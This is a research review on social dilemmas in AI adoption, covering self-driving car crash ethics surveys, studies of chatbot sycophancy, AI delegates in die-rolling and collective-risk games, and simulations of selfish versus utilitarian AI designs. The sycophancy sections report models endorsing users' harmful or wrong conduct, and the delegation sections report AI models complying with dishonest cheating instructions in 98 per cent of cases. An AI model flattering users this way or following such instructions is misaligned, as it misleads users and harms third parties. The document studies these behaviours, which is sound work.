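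A rule requiring self-driving cars to minimise casualties could increase deaths if it delayed their adoption, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose human drivers kill 10,000 people a year in some country, self-driving cars would prevent 8,000 of those deaths, and the rule would prevent another 100. Without the rule, the cars would prevent 240,000 deaths over 30 years. If the rule delayed the cars by a year, they would prevent 8,100 deaths a year for 29 years, or 234,900 in total, which is 5,100 fewer.

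More generally, let *S* be the lives that the cars save each year without the rule, *r* the extra lives the rule saves each year, *T* the number of years counted and *D* the delay in years. The rule does more harm than good when (*S* + *r*)(*T* − *D*) is less than *ST*, which means when

*D* > *rT*/(*S* + *r*).

With the numbers above, any delay longer than about four and a half months causes more deaths than the rule prevents. If the rule saved 1,000 extra people a year instead of 100, it could delay the cars by up to three years and four months and still save lives overall. A rule can justify less delay when these dilemmas are rarer.

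If a rule permanently deters some people from buying self-driving cars, the deaths those cars would have prevented continue every year. In this example, 2,000 people a year still die with self-driving cars that lack the rule. Even a rule that prevented all 2,000 deaths would increase total deaths if it permanently deterred more than one in five buyers, assuming lives saved are proportional to the number of self-driving cars in use.

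The warning depends on how many people would refuse, and the only evidence for that is the purchase ratings. Reading about the dilemmas does not seem to put buyers off by itself. For the chapter on the opt-out, Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed 369 people in the US, 264 of whom had never heard of the problem. Half of these 264 read three dilemmas before answering questions about self-driving cars, and the other half read them afterwards. Both groups rated their willingness to buy at about 3 on a seven-point scale. However, the experiment did not tell anyone that a car would have to follow a particular rule, which is what would trigger an opt-out.

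### Was the question one-sided?

In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) criticise the 2015 surveys because respondents imagined themselves only inside the car, although car buyers are sometimes pedestrians too. People who forgot this would underestimate how much they would benefit from casualty-minimising cars. In that case, ignorance rather than free riding would explain the gap.

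In the first experiment in *Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik had 300 people read about a car heading for ten pedestrians. Some read that they were the passenger, and others that they could be the passenger or one of the pedestrians. Two further groups read the same scenarios about a stranger. Everyone rated how moral two cars were, one of them designed to minimise casualties, and divided an imaginary £50,000 between them. When the scenario covered both roles, people judged the casualty-minimising car more moral and also put more money towards it, so the inconsistency between moral approval and spending disappeared.

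But the second scenario changes the choice as well as adding information. A person who might be inside the car or in front of it is choosing a rule both for the car that carries her and for cars that could kill her. A real buyer chooses only her own car, which won't change how other people's cars behave when she is on foot. If people face a social dilemma, we would expect them to favour the casualty-minimising car when one decision covers both roles, and Martin and colleagues found that they do. To isolate the effect of ignorance, an experimenter would have to remind people that they are also pedestrians, while making clear that they are choosing only the car they will ride in.

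Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, asked people to judge crashes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. In their first experiment, with 325 people in Germany, passengers were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger and pedestrians the most willing. Across the experiments, though, most people in every role accepted the passenger's death when it would save many others. Mayer and colleagues also used an indirect questioning technique to check whether respondents were just trying to look good, and found no sign of it. This counts against the idea that approval of self-sacrifice is insincere, but they asked only what the car should do, not which car people would buy.

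### Different answers in Britain, Japan and China

A later survey that asked about buying found a much smaller gap. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan, recruited online without random sampling. Respondents could choose a car that always saved the greater number of people, always saved its occupants, always saved pedestrians, or picked at random whom to save.

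In the UK, 55 per cent wanted all cars to save the greater number, and 46 per cent would choose that setting for their own car. Only 23 per cent would choose to protect the occupants. In Japan, the most popular setting was saving pedestrians, which 55 per cent wanted for all cars and 57 per cent for their own. Only 16 per cent wanted their own car to put its occupants first. So most people in both countries gave similar answers to the moral question and the purchase question, though the differences were statistically significant.

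Respondents' choices changed when they thought about relatives, as in the 2015 surveys. When they imagined that a young family member would often be a passenger, the share choosing the occupant-protecting car rose to 57 per cent in the UK and 40 per cent in Japan. When they imagined that the relative would often be a pedestrian, half of UK respondents and 74 per cent of Japanese respondents chose to save pedestrians. Many parents are in both situations, so their answers may depend on which one a survey brings to mind.

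Takaguchi and colleagues also asked how likely people were to buy a driverless car if every such car had the same setting. They had asked about driverless cars in general first, without mentioning crash settings. The average answers, from 1 (not likely) to 7 (extremely likely), were:

| Setting for all driverless cars | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 5.13 | 5.66 |
| Save the greater number | 4.14 | 4.17 |
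| Save the occupants | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| Save pedestrians | 3.58 | 4.77 |

A rule that protected occupants put people off about as much as one that saved the greater number. Selfishness cannot explain that, because the protective rule gives selfish buyers what they want. Some people may dislike having no choice, and others may object to the protective rule on moral grounds. The order of the questions could also be part of the reason, since people first thought about a safer car in general and then about who would die in it. Study 6 in 2015 covered only a casualty-minimising rule, so it could not separate a dislike of being sacrificed from these other reasons.

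Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that more people would buy driverless cars if each buyer could choose the setting. In the UK, about 77 per cent were willing to buy at least one of the three cars, but only 12 per cent would buy all three. Letting buyers choose would still leave the original social dilemma in place for anyone who wants other people's cars to save the greater number and their own car to save its owner.

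Survey respondents also chose between cars with different settings and prices, which made it possible to estimate the monetary value of these preferences. On average, UK respondents would have wanted a discount of about £3,170 to accept a car that saved its occupants instead of one that saved the greater number. In Japan, the equivalent was about £6,470. However, 65 of the 186 UK respondents preferred the car that protected its occupants. The purchases and prices were imaginary, so hypothetical bias may have inflated these amounts.

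In China, by contrast, a survey of 580 people summarised by Takaguchi and colleagues found no clear moral preference between saving the greater number and saving the occupants, but respondents would pay more for a car that saved the occupants. *Public Responses to Selfish and Utilitarian Self-Driving Vehicles* (Liu, 2021), also based on research in China, found that participants judged the two kinds of car equally right, and concludes that the selfish one seems more socially acceptable. If people do not think the casualty-minimising car is morally better, preferring the protective car does not contradict their values.

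### Driving off a virtual cliff

Written scenarios give people time to compose a respectable answer. For *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) instead put 189 people in the driver's seat of a virtual-reality car. In the self-sacrifice trials, the car came down a mountain road with two to seven people standing in the left lane. The right lane ended in a chasm, so drivers could save the group only by going over the edge.

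About half of the participants were consistently willing to sacrifice themselves, even for the smallest groups. In the best-fitting model for the whole sample, people switched to self-sacrifice once there were five or more people in the road. When the driver was safe and two groups of strangers were in the way, nearly everyone spared the larger group, even when it was two people against one. Drivers therefore gave their own lives some extra weight, but most would still sacrifice themselves for a large enough group.

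Some participants said afterwards that they had driven into the group because the car seemed too slow to do more than injure people. This would make them look more selfish than they were. But driving off a virtual cliff had no real consequences for them, so the choices are not revealed preferences. The drivers were also deciding in the moment, whereas a buyer decides in a showroom, perhaps with children in mind. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) also reports a surprisingly high willingness to self-sacrifice, but it may not be independent confirmation, because it comes from the same German university and, like the first study, had 189 participants.

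### Small risks on every trip

Another objection is that real cars almost never face such a choice. Kahl quotes a self-driving car engineer who says the answer to the dilemma is almost always to "slam on the brakes". Braking is easier to control than swerving, and a car's sensors are most reliable at detecting what is directly ahead.

Real outcomes are also uncertain, and people judge uncertain cases differently. Kahl describes an experiment by Meder and colleagues in which a car could brake in its lane, with a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian, or swerve and perhaps hit a bystander. When both risks were 50 per cent, more people preferred the car to stay in its lane. When the risk to the bystander was unknown, people wanted a self-driving car to stay even if it had an 80 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian. Approval of casualty-minimising cars in the 2015 surveys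 may therefore depend partly on the guarantee that swerving would save ten lives.

Bonnefon and colleagues accept that the dilemmas are unrealistic, but reply that they simplify a choice cars make all the time. A car that overtakes a cyclist while a lorry passes on the other side has to decide how much room to leave each. If it moves away from the lorry, its passengers are a little safer and the cyclist is in slightly more danger. You couldn't detect the policy from a single trip, but it would show up in the casualty figures for thousands of cars over millions of miles.

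Their example compares a car whose crashes kill two pedestrians for every passenger with one whose crashes kill seven. Suppose that over the same distance the first car kills two passengers and four pedestrians, while the second kills one passenger and seven pedestrians. The second car halves the risk to its passengers but causes eight deaths instead of six. A buyer who looks only at passenger safety would choose it, much as some people choose a heavier car. Faced with a similar trade-off, many regulators banned bull bars, the metal grilles on the front of some vehicles, because the bars disproportionately harmed pedestrians and people in other cars.

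Software can make this trade-off explicit. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a program that generates many possible paths for the next stretch of road and calculates the risk of each path to every nearby road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program estimates harm from the speed and mass of the vehicles, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. It ignores the person's age and gender.

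The program first sets aside paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk. For example, it would stay behind a cyclist if overtaking were too dangerous. It then scores each remaining path on a combination of risk, travel time and comfort, and takes the best one. If every path exceeds the maximum, it chooses among them by risk alone.

Four principles determine the risk part of the cost:

- The average risk to everyone involved should be low.
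- The differences in risk between people should be small.
- The worst harm that anyone might suffer should be as small as possible, however unlikely it is.
- Risk to people who created the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules, should count for somewhat less.

These principles can conflict, so someone has to decide how much weight each one gets. Suppose one path carries a risk of 1 in a million for the passenger and 4 in a million for a cyclist, while another carries 3 in a million for each. The first has a lower average risk, 2.5 in a million against 3, but the second spreads the risk equally. If the program counts only these two principles, it takes the second path only if equality has more than a sixth of the weight of the average. A passenger who cared only about their own safety would want the first path, and could defend it by pointing to the lower average.

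The surveys provide little evidence about how people would choose between such weights. Participants in Study 3 had to imagine certain death, but a buyer of this software would accept only a minute increase in risk on each trip. Many people might ignore an increase that small. The median rating of 19 therefore doesn't show that customers would reject a car because it gave cyclists more room.

Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff note in their 2023 review, *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, that carmakers are very reluctant to say whom their cars should save, because any answer could alienate either their customers or everyone else. They also cite evidence that industry experts favour passengers more than the general public does.

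Robotaxis, driverless cars that people hire by the trip, give customers even less say in this decision. A rider with Waymo, which operates them in several US cities, can choose the destination and ask the car to pull over, but can't choose whose safety comes first. Waymo publishes its cars' crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers, including rates for crashes that injure pedestrians and cyclists. These figures can show whether the cars are safer than human drivers for people outside the car as well as for passengers, but not how the software weighs one group's safety against the other's. A rider willing to pay a little more for a car that gave cyclists extra room therefore wouldn't know which company to choose.

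## Do people choose assistants that take their side at others' expense?

People ask chatbots about their quarrels every day, whereas few car buyers will ever find out whom their self-driving car would sacrifice in a crash. A chatbot's reply can support the user or present the absent person's side. Because people already use chatbots, researchers can test real products instead of describing imaginary ones. In some experiments on AI delegates, participants' choices also affected how much money they earned.

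### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often 11 AI models approve of what users have done or plan to do. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other developers. They counted only answers that took a clear position. People responding to ordinary requests for advice endorsed the action in 39 per cent of these answers, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher.

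The next test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, yet the models endorsed the poster's behaviour 51 per cent of the time. The models also endorsed the behaviour in 47 per cent of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

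The Decoder describes one of the forum cases. A visitor to a park with no bins had hung their rubbish on a tree and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when there are no bins. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, called the visitor's intention "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. The answer flattered the visitor, but someone else would have to clear up the rubbish. OpenAI reported changes to its next main model, GPT-5, to make it less sycophantic, but a later test of open-ended personal advice still found a good deal of sycophancy.

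Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 US participants to test how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four conflicts from the forum. They read either a sycophantic reply that backed them or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as commercial products do.

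The table shows how much difference the sycophantic version made, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participant's rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I trust the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
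| I trust the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| I would come back for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The sycophantic replies made people more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends, and people liked these replies better. The effects on judgement were smallest for real conflicts. In those cases, people's conviction that they were right rose by about 25 per cent, their willingness to repair the conflict fell by about 10 per cent, and their intention to use the assistant again rose by about 13 per cent.

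These ratings are stated preferences and intentions. The closest measure of behaviour is a message that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Seventy-five per cent of those who had read the non-sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read the sycophantic one.

The experiments also don't show that people would choose a flattering assistant over an honest one, because each participant saw only one kind. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval and did not include a neutral version, since readers often took neutral replies as approval. Participants may therefore have disliked being told off more than they enjoyed being flattered, and an assistant that gently raised the other person's point of view might have done better than the disapproving one.

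These participants seem to have acted more from ignorance, with some temptation mixed in, than as free riders. A free rider knows that he benefits at someone else's expense, but participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, those who thought their adviser more objective were also more strongly affected by its flattery. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, so users saw little to suggest that anyone was losing out.

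In the second experiment, half the participants were told that a person had written the reply and half that an AI had. They trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to their judgement either. But participants were not told that the adviser was inclined to agree with them. Researchers could give people that warning and then let them choose an adviser, to test whether they prefer flattery when they recognise it.

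In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng accepts that the flattering replies changed people's intentions but questions the method. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes two of the letter's main points. The first is that strangers on a forum may be a poor standard of comparison, because people in real relationships flatter each other too. The second is that making AI less sycophantic could also make it seem less empathetic and less usable, which would put off some of the people who now adopt it.

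In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human standard is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They got similar results when they compared the models with paid online workers instead of forum readers. It is still unknown whether a friend would flatter as much as a chatbot. The choice of human standard affects how unusual the models appear, but it has little bearing on the three experiments, which compared one reply with another. Meng's point about adoption matters more for the gap. If users value the empathy and get the flattery along with it, a developer that removes both will lose customers who never wanted flattery.

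People sometimes prefer an adviser who disagrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 2026) showed 121 people in the US and UK three AI advisers side by side. Each participant completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children. One adviser recommended the option the participant's values favoured, for reasons that fitted those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option, for instance by arguing that the extra salary is a way of caring for the children.

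Participants chose the third adviser 40 per cent of the time, about eight percentage points more often than the one that agreed with them on everything. The preference faded when Park and colleagues asked participants which adviser they would use for new tasks. The share who would use none of the three also rose, from 12 per cent for a consultation to 38 per cent if the AI would act on their behalf.

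These choices were hypothetical, and Park and colleagues inferred from the questionnaire which option each person favoured, so some participants may actually have wanted the "opposite" option. The *Science* experiments also involved a different situation. Someone who has already behaved badly towards a friend may be looking for an excuse, whereas a person deciding about a promotion has done nothing wrong yet and can use a good counterargument.

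### How ratings turn into flattery

Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings. People compare two replies to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. If raters like agreement even slightly more than criticism, the model can end up agreeing far more often than one would expect from that preference.

The arithmetic is easiest to see in direct preference optimisation, a widely used method of this kind. Suppose a share *p* of raters prefer an agreeable reply to a critical one. The method also has a setting, *β*, that controls how far training may pull the model away from its original behaviour, with lower values allowing more change. If training ran until it could improve no further, the odds of an agreeable reply against a critical one would become

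new odds = old odds × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/*β*).

Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give either reply, and 60 per cent of raters prefer the agreeable one. With *β* at 1, the trained model agrees 60 per cent of the time. With *β* at 0.1, the odds of agreement become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model agrees 98 per cent of the time and the 40 per cent of raters who preferred criticism hardly ever get it. Real training stops earlier and covers many kinds of question at once, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

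In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this kind of training and tested the result on the people who had supplied the ratings. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated replies from various chatbots. The researchers used these ratings to train two versions of Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta. One version learned from everyone's ratings pooled together, and the other also learned what each person had liked. In September 2025, 530 of the original raters returned and, without knowing which was which, talked to both versions, the model without the extra training, and a fourth version that worked from a written description of the user.

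The raters preferred the two trained versions. After seeing one reply from each model, they picked the individually trained version 32 per cent of the time, the pooled version 28 per cent, the untrained model 22 per cent and the model given a written description 18 per cent. Training the model for each individual therefore added little beyond the pooled training.

Training also made the models half a point more sycophantic, 0.63 points more inclined to act as the user's friend, and about half a point more specific, on a scale from 1 to 10 scored by another AI model. Their replies became longer too. Users rewarded all of these changes, but some more than others. When Kirk and colleagues separated the effects, an extra point of specificity was associated with a rating almost five points higher out of 100, and an extra point of sycophancy with one 2.25 points higher.

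At 2.25 rating points per point of sycophancy, a half-point increase in sycophancy corresponds to about 1.1 rating points. The trained versions beat the untrained model by 4.3 and 5.8 points, so by this rough estimate sycophancy accounts for perhaps a fifth to a quarter of their advantage. More specific answers account for about twice as much. The raters liked sycophancy, but they mostly wanted useful replies.

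Participants also stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, between $0 and $10. Compared with the untrained model, they offered on average 43 cents more for the individually trained version, 33 cents more for the pooled version, and 22 cents less for the version with a written description. Kirk and colleagues used a random-price method that rewards honest bids, but nobody paid, so the bids are stated preferences. The 43-cent difference also reflects everything that training changed, including reply length and flattery.

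Even within this experiment, the model a participant said they preferred was often not the one they spoke to first or wrote to most. Ratings matched behaviour about 30 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing among four models.

OpenAI has faced the same problem with real customers. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become so flattering that users complained and mocked it. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and so many users demanded the old model back that OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

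The first episode shows that users can dislike blatant flattery, and that a developer may act against its own ratings when they do. The second is harder to interpret. Some people cared enough about GPT-4o to keep paying for a subscription to use it. But they had grown used to its style, and many praised its warmth, so their loyalty doesn't show that they valued its readiness to agree with them. The loud complaints also don't show what share of ChatGPT's users felt this way.

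### Telling a machine to cheat

An AI delegate acts on a user's instructions, so an experimenter can see directly whether the user asks for something dishonest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a die-rolling game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. A participant rolls a die in private ten times, reports each result, and is paid the reported number in cents. An honest player earns about 35 cents on average, and a player who reports ten sixes earns 60.

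In the first study, 597 people played the game in one of four ways. Some reported their own rolls. Others had to delegate the reports to a machine by writing a rule for each number, choosing one of three sets of examples for it to learn from, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were almost the same.

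| How people gave their reports or instructions | Share who were honest | Honest options on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% | Any truthful report |
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% | One complete set of rules |
| Chose a set of training examples | About 50% | 1 of 3 |
| Set a dial | About 15% | 1 of 7 |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's moral discomfort with cheating. A person who cheats by writing rules has to tell the machine to report a six when the die shows a two. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to spell that out, so they can tell themselves they didn't ask for a lie.

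The last column gives reason for some caution about the size of the effect. Only the far end of the dial counted as honest, and someone who moved it one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. People who set the dial at random would therefore have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time, almost exactly the observed figure. The main findings held when Köbis and colleagues used the average number reported instead of these categories, and people were also more likely to cheat fully, rather than a little, when the instructions were vague. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but 15 per cent is not a good estimate of how many people are honest when they set the dial.

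Most people instruct today's AI systems in ordinary language. When 390 people wrote such instructions for the die game, about 25 per cent said they had asked for some cheating. A similar share cheated with explicit rules, and a far larger share did with the dial. They also asked human agents to cheat about as often as they asked machines. The chance to be vague seems to matter more than whether the agent is a machine.

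AI agents followed dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview with two of the researchers, people given a plainly dishonest instruction fully complied only 25 to 40 per cent of the time, even though complying earned them money. Without extra safeguards, three of the four AI models tested complied in 98 per cent of cases. Dishonesty could therefore rise sharply if people delegate to AI instead of to other people, even if what users want doesn't change. The four models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their developers have since replaced, so the figure may not hold for current products.

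Köbis argues in the interview that the market rewards AI systems that go along with questionable requests, a plausible argument that his own experiments do little to support. He says such a system may attract more users than one that refuses, and that a user whose AI helps them cheat without feeling bad "might rate it five stars". But when people in the experiments could choose whether to delegate, about half did so, whether they had the rules, the examples or the dial. The dial made it much easier to cheat without feeling bad, yet it did not lead more people to delegate. In the studies with ordinary language, about 75 per cent of people who had tried both delegating and doing the work said they would rather do such tasks themselves.

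Ignorance doesn't explain much of the cheating either. In follow-up work led by Neele Engelmann, which Rahwan and Köbis describe in the interview, telling people how the system worked did not reduce dishonest use, but relabelling the profit end of the dial "maximize cheating" did. People seem to have known roughly what they were asking for, and to have cheated less when the label made it hard to pretend they didn't.

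These choices had real payoffs, so they are revealed preferences, but the stakes were small. Cheating a university's research budget out of 25 cents is very different from taking a restaurant's tables. The last of the four studies came closer to ordinary life with a tax game in which people could under-report their income at others' expense. Rahwan says most participants preferred to do that task themselves too.

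### Delegates that help a group succeed

Delegation can also make people more cooperative. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which six players each start with 40 units of experimental money. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90 per cent chance that everyone loses everything. Researchers use the game as a simple model of problems such as climate change, where a group has to contribute now to avoid a disaster later.

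If all six players give 20 units, they reach the target and each keeps 20. A free rider who gives nothing keeps all 40 if the other five make up the difference by giving 24 each, which leaves them with 16. But if the group misses the target, the free rider has only a one-in-ten chance of keeping the 40 units, or 4 on average. So when a player's 20 units decide whether the group reaches the target, the player keeps 20 by giving them and an average of 4 by withholding them.

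That makes the game different from the example of the 100 users and the considerate booking assistant, where a user always did better by declining. In the collective-risk game, even a selfish player has good reason to contribute if they expect the others to do their part.

In some groups, people played the game themselves. In others, each player chose one of five ready-made programs to play for them, and in the rest, each player set up their own program. Players who used a program could not step in once the game began. Eight of the 12 groups that played without programs reached the target, compared with 13 of the 15 that chose ready-made programs and seven of the eight that set up their own. With so few groups, at least four of the seven failures would fall among those playing without programs about one time in six, even if delegation made no difference.

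The programs that people set up were mostly cooperative. About 31 per cent gave the fair share of two units in every round, and about 41 per cent gave more when the rest of the group was giving too little. Only 8 per cent never gave anything. Yet participants wrongly expected the programs to contribute less than people would. Someone who cooperates only when others do might therefore refuse to join a group of AI delegates that would have done its share.

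Fernández Domingos and colleagues think delegation works here as a commitment. A player who has settled on a strategy beforehand can't later give in to temptation, or stop contributing out of anger at someone who gave nothing. They describe earlier experiments by de Melo and colleagues that suggest the machine itself may matter little. People treated others more fairly when they acted through a programmed agent, but they were just as fair when they wrote down in advance what they would do in each situation.

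The experiments differ in many ways that might explain why their results seem to conflict. People who misreport a die roll are certain to gain, at the expense of researchers they will never meet, while players who hold back in the collective-risk game may lose their own money. Misreporting a roll is also a lie, whereas giving nothing to the fund breaks no rule. The instructions differed too. Choosing a program that gives two units in every round is a precise instruction, more like writing rules for the die game than turning its dial. People cheated least when they wrote rules.

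An assistant that books restaurant tables is more like the die game, because strangers bear the losses and the user can keep the instruction as vague as "get me the best table". An assistant that manages a block of flats' shared battery, one of Fernández Domingos and colleagues' own examples, is closer to the collective-risk game, since its user also loses power if everyone draws too much. An experimenter could test which difference matters most by giving people a dial with vague settings in a game where their own group might lose.

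The group's success did not make delegation popular. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that players in these experiments ended up with very unequal earnings, and that most said afterwards they would rather play for themselves. Han and colleagues suggest the inequality may be the reason. A program that makes up for what others fail to give is good for the group, but its owner pays the free riders' share and cannot stop it halfway through.

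People who use considerate assistants also risk having others exploit those assistants. Han and colleagues review experiments in which people cooperated less with artificial agents than with other people, and were keen to exploit them. They warn that if rules required AI systems to cooperate with every user, such exploitation could become normal. A person might therefore decline a considerate assistant because they expect other people to take advantage of it. Their motive would be self-protection rather than free riding, but both motives lead to the same purchase.

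### Adopting selfishness by accident

People who choose an assistant for its capability may also end up with a self-serving one. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had AI models play economic games in which each player could contribute to a shared benefit or keep their money. Models that reasoned step by step before answering cooperated less than models that answered directly, and were less willing to punish players who kept everything. In repeated games, groups with more of these reasoning models earned less in total.

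The models dated from early 2025 and played for themselves rather than for a user, so the result may not hold for newer models or for a delegate clearly instructed to be fair. But if it does, someone who buys a reasoning model because it is good at contracts and spreadsheets will also get a tougher negotiator. Demand for ability could then spread selfish delegates that nobody asked for. Developers might prevent this by training for cooperation separately, if models can become more capable without becoming more selfish.

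Users could avoid this more easily if they could predict how a delegate will behave, but they seem to be bad at it. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make decisions about risk, patience, sharing and strategy, and then to predict what an AI model would choose for a human user. Participants had a financial incentive to answer well. Their predictions were much closer to people's choices than to the AI's, and each person tended to expect the AI to choose as they had.

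This mistake can make a fair-minded person look selfish. Suppose Ana and Ben each use an AI delegate to divide $10 with a stranger repeatedly. Ana would split the money equally and assumes the delegate will too. Ben wants as much as he can get and knows that this delegate keeps $8 for its user. Both buy it, and they look the same in the sales figures. If the seller had to show them a record of the delegate's last 50 divisions, Ana would look for a different product and Ben would not. The same mistake can also leave a selfish buyer with a delegate that is more generous than he would like. He will probably notice that his share is smaller than he expected, whereas Ana sees only that she keeps getting $8.

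## Which kind of AI spreads when everyone chooses freely?

How much an AI delegate earns for its user depends on how other people's delegates behave. One that splits money fairly does well among others like it and badly among delegates that keep $8 out of every $10. As one kind becomes more common, the others' earnings change, and an hour-long experiment can't follow these changes for long. Researchers therefore model an invented population, give its members rules for choosing an AI, and work out which kind they end up with. The results show only what would happen if the model's assumptions were true. They are neither stated nor revealed preferences, because nobody answers a survey or spends real money.

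### Five hundred simulated people

*Norms for Beneficial A.I* (Fernandes, Santos and Lopes, 2020) simulates 500 people who meet in pairs. At each meeting, both people pick one of four actions, and their payoffs depend on the combination. The program draws new payoffs for all 16 combinations every time. For each combination, it picks a random number between −3 and 3, gives that amount to one person, takes it from the other, and adds a small bonus for each. For example, one person might get 2 plus a bonus of 0.4, and the other −2 plus a bonus of 0.2.

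Each person's winnings come mostly from the other's losses. The bonuses average 0.3 and tend to be larger when more money changes hands, so the best combination for the pair often makes one of them lose heavily.

A person's wealth is their total after meeting everyone else once. Without AI, the average is 149, or about 0.3 per meeting. People would get the same by choosing at random, because everyone's efforts to win cancel out.

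People without AI misjudge the payoffs. The errors can reach 5 points for the most able person and 10 for the least able, although no payoff is above 4.2. People then choose a Nash equilibrium of the game they think they are playing, which is a pair of actions from which neither side would gain by switching alone. An AI system sees the true payoffs for both sides and can predict what a person without AI will do. Fernandes and colleagues compare four designs:

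| Design | Against a person without AI | Against another AI |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | Plays a Nash equilibrium of the true game | The same |
| Selfish | Takes the action that pays its owner most | Plays a Nash equilibrium |
| Utilitarian | Takes the action with the largest total for the pair | The same |
| Human conscious | Tries to leave people no worse off, on average, than if they had met a person | Plays a Nash equilibrium |

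The selfish design is a self-serving system. The utilitarian design is an extreme form of socially aligned AI because it gives its owner no priority over strangers.

The human-conscious design compares the total points won by the people it has met with its estimate of what they would have won against ordinary people. If they have won 40 points and the estimate is 42, it is 2 points behind. At the next meeting, it therefore considers only actions that leave the other person with a gain, and takes the one with the largest total for the pair. Once it is level or ahead, it considers only actions that leave its owner with a gain, and again takes the one with the largest total for the pair. If no action qualifies, it behaves like the utilitarian design.

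### Copying whoever is richer

At the start, 90 per cent of the population has no AI, and the other 10 per cent is divided equally among the four designs. At each step, the program picks two people at random. If they differ in which AI they use, or in whether they use one at all, the first may copy the second. The probability is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*β*(*f*₂ − *f*₁))),

where *f*₁ is the first person's wealth, *f*₂ is the second person's, and *β* determines how strongly wealth affects the decision. Fernandes and colleagues set *β* at 0.1. People then copy an equally wealthy person half the time, someone 10 points richer 73 per cent of the time, and someone 50 points richer more than 99 per cent of the time. They occasionally copy a poorer person too. There is also a 1 in 2,000 chance at each step that a person changes at random.

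Anyone can drop an AI or exchange it for another design, but a person needs wealth above 37 to get a first one. That threshold is a quarter of average wealth in a world without AI. It is only a minimum requirement, because the published steps do not deduct it from the person's wealth.

The table shows where the population settles. The average for the second row follows from the other figures in that row.

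| What is on sale | Share with AI | Wealth with AI | Wealth without AI | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | – | 149 | 149 |
| All four designs | 54%, selfish | 370 | −104 | 152 |
| Selfish only | 25% | 510 | 31 | 151 |
| Equilibrium only | 60% | 229 | 38 | 152 |
| Human conscious only | 40% | 168 | 172 | 170 |
| Utilitarian only | 0% | – | 149 | 149 |
| All four designs, free | 100%, mostly selfish | 150 | – | 150 |

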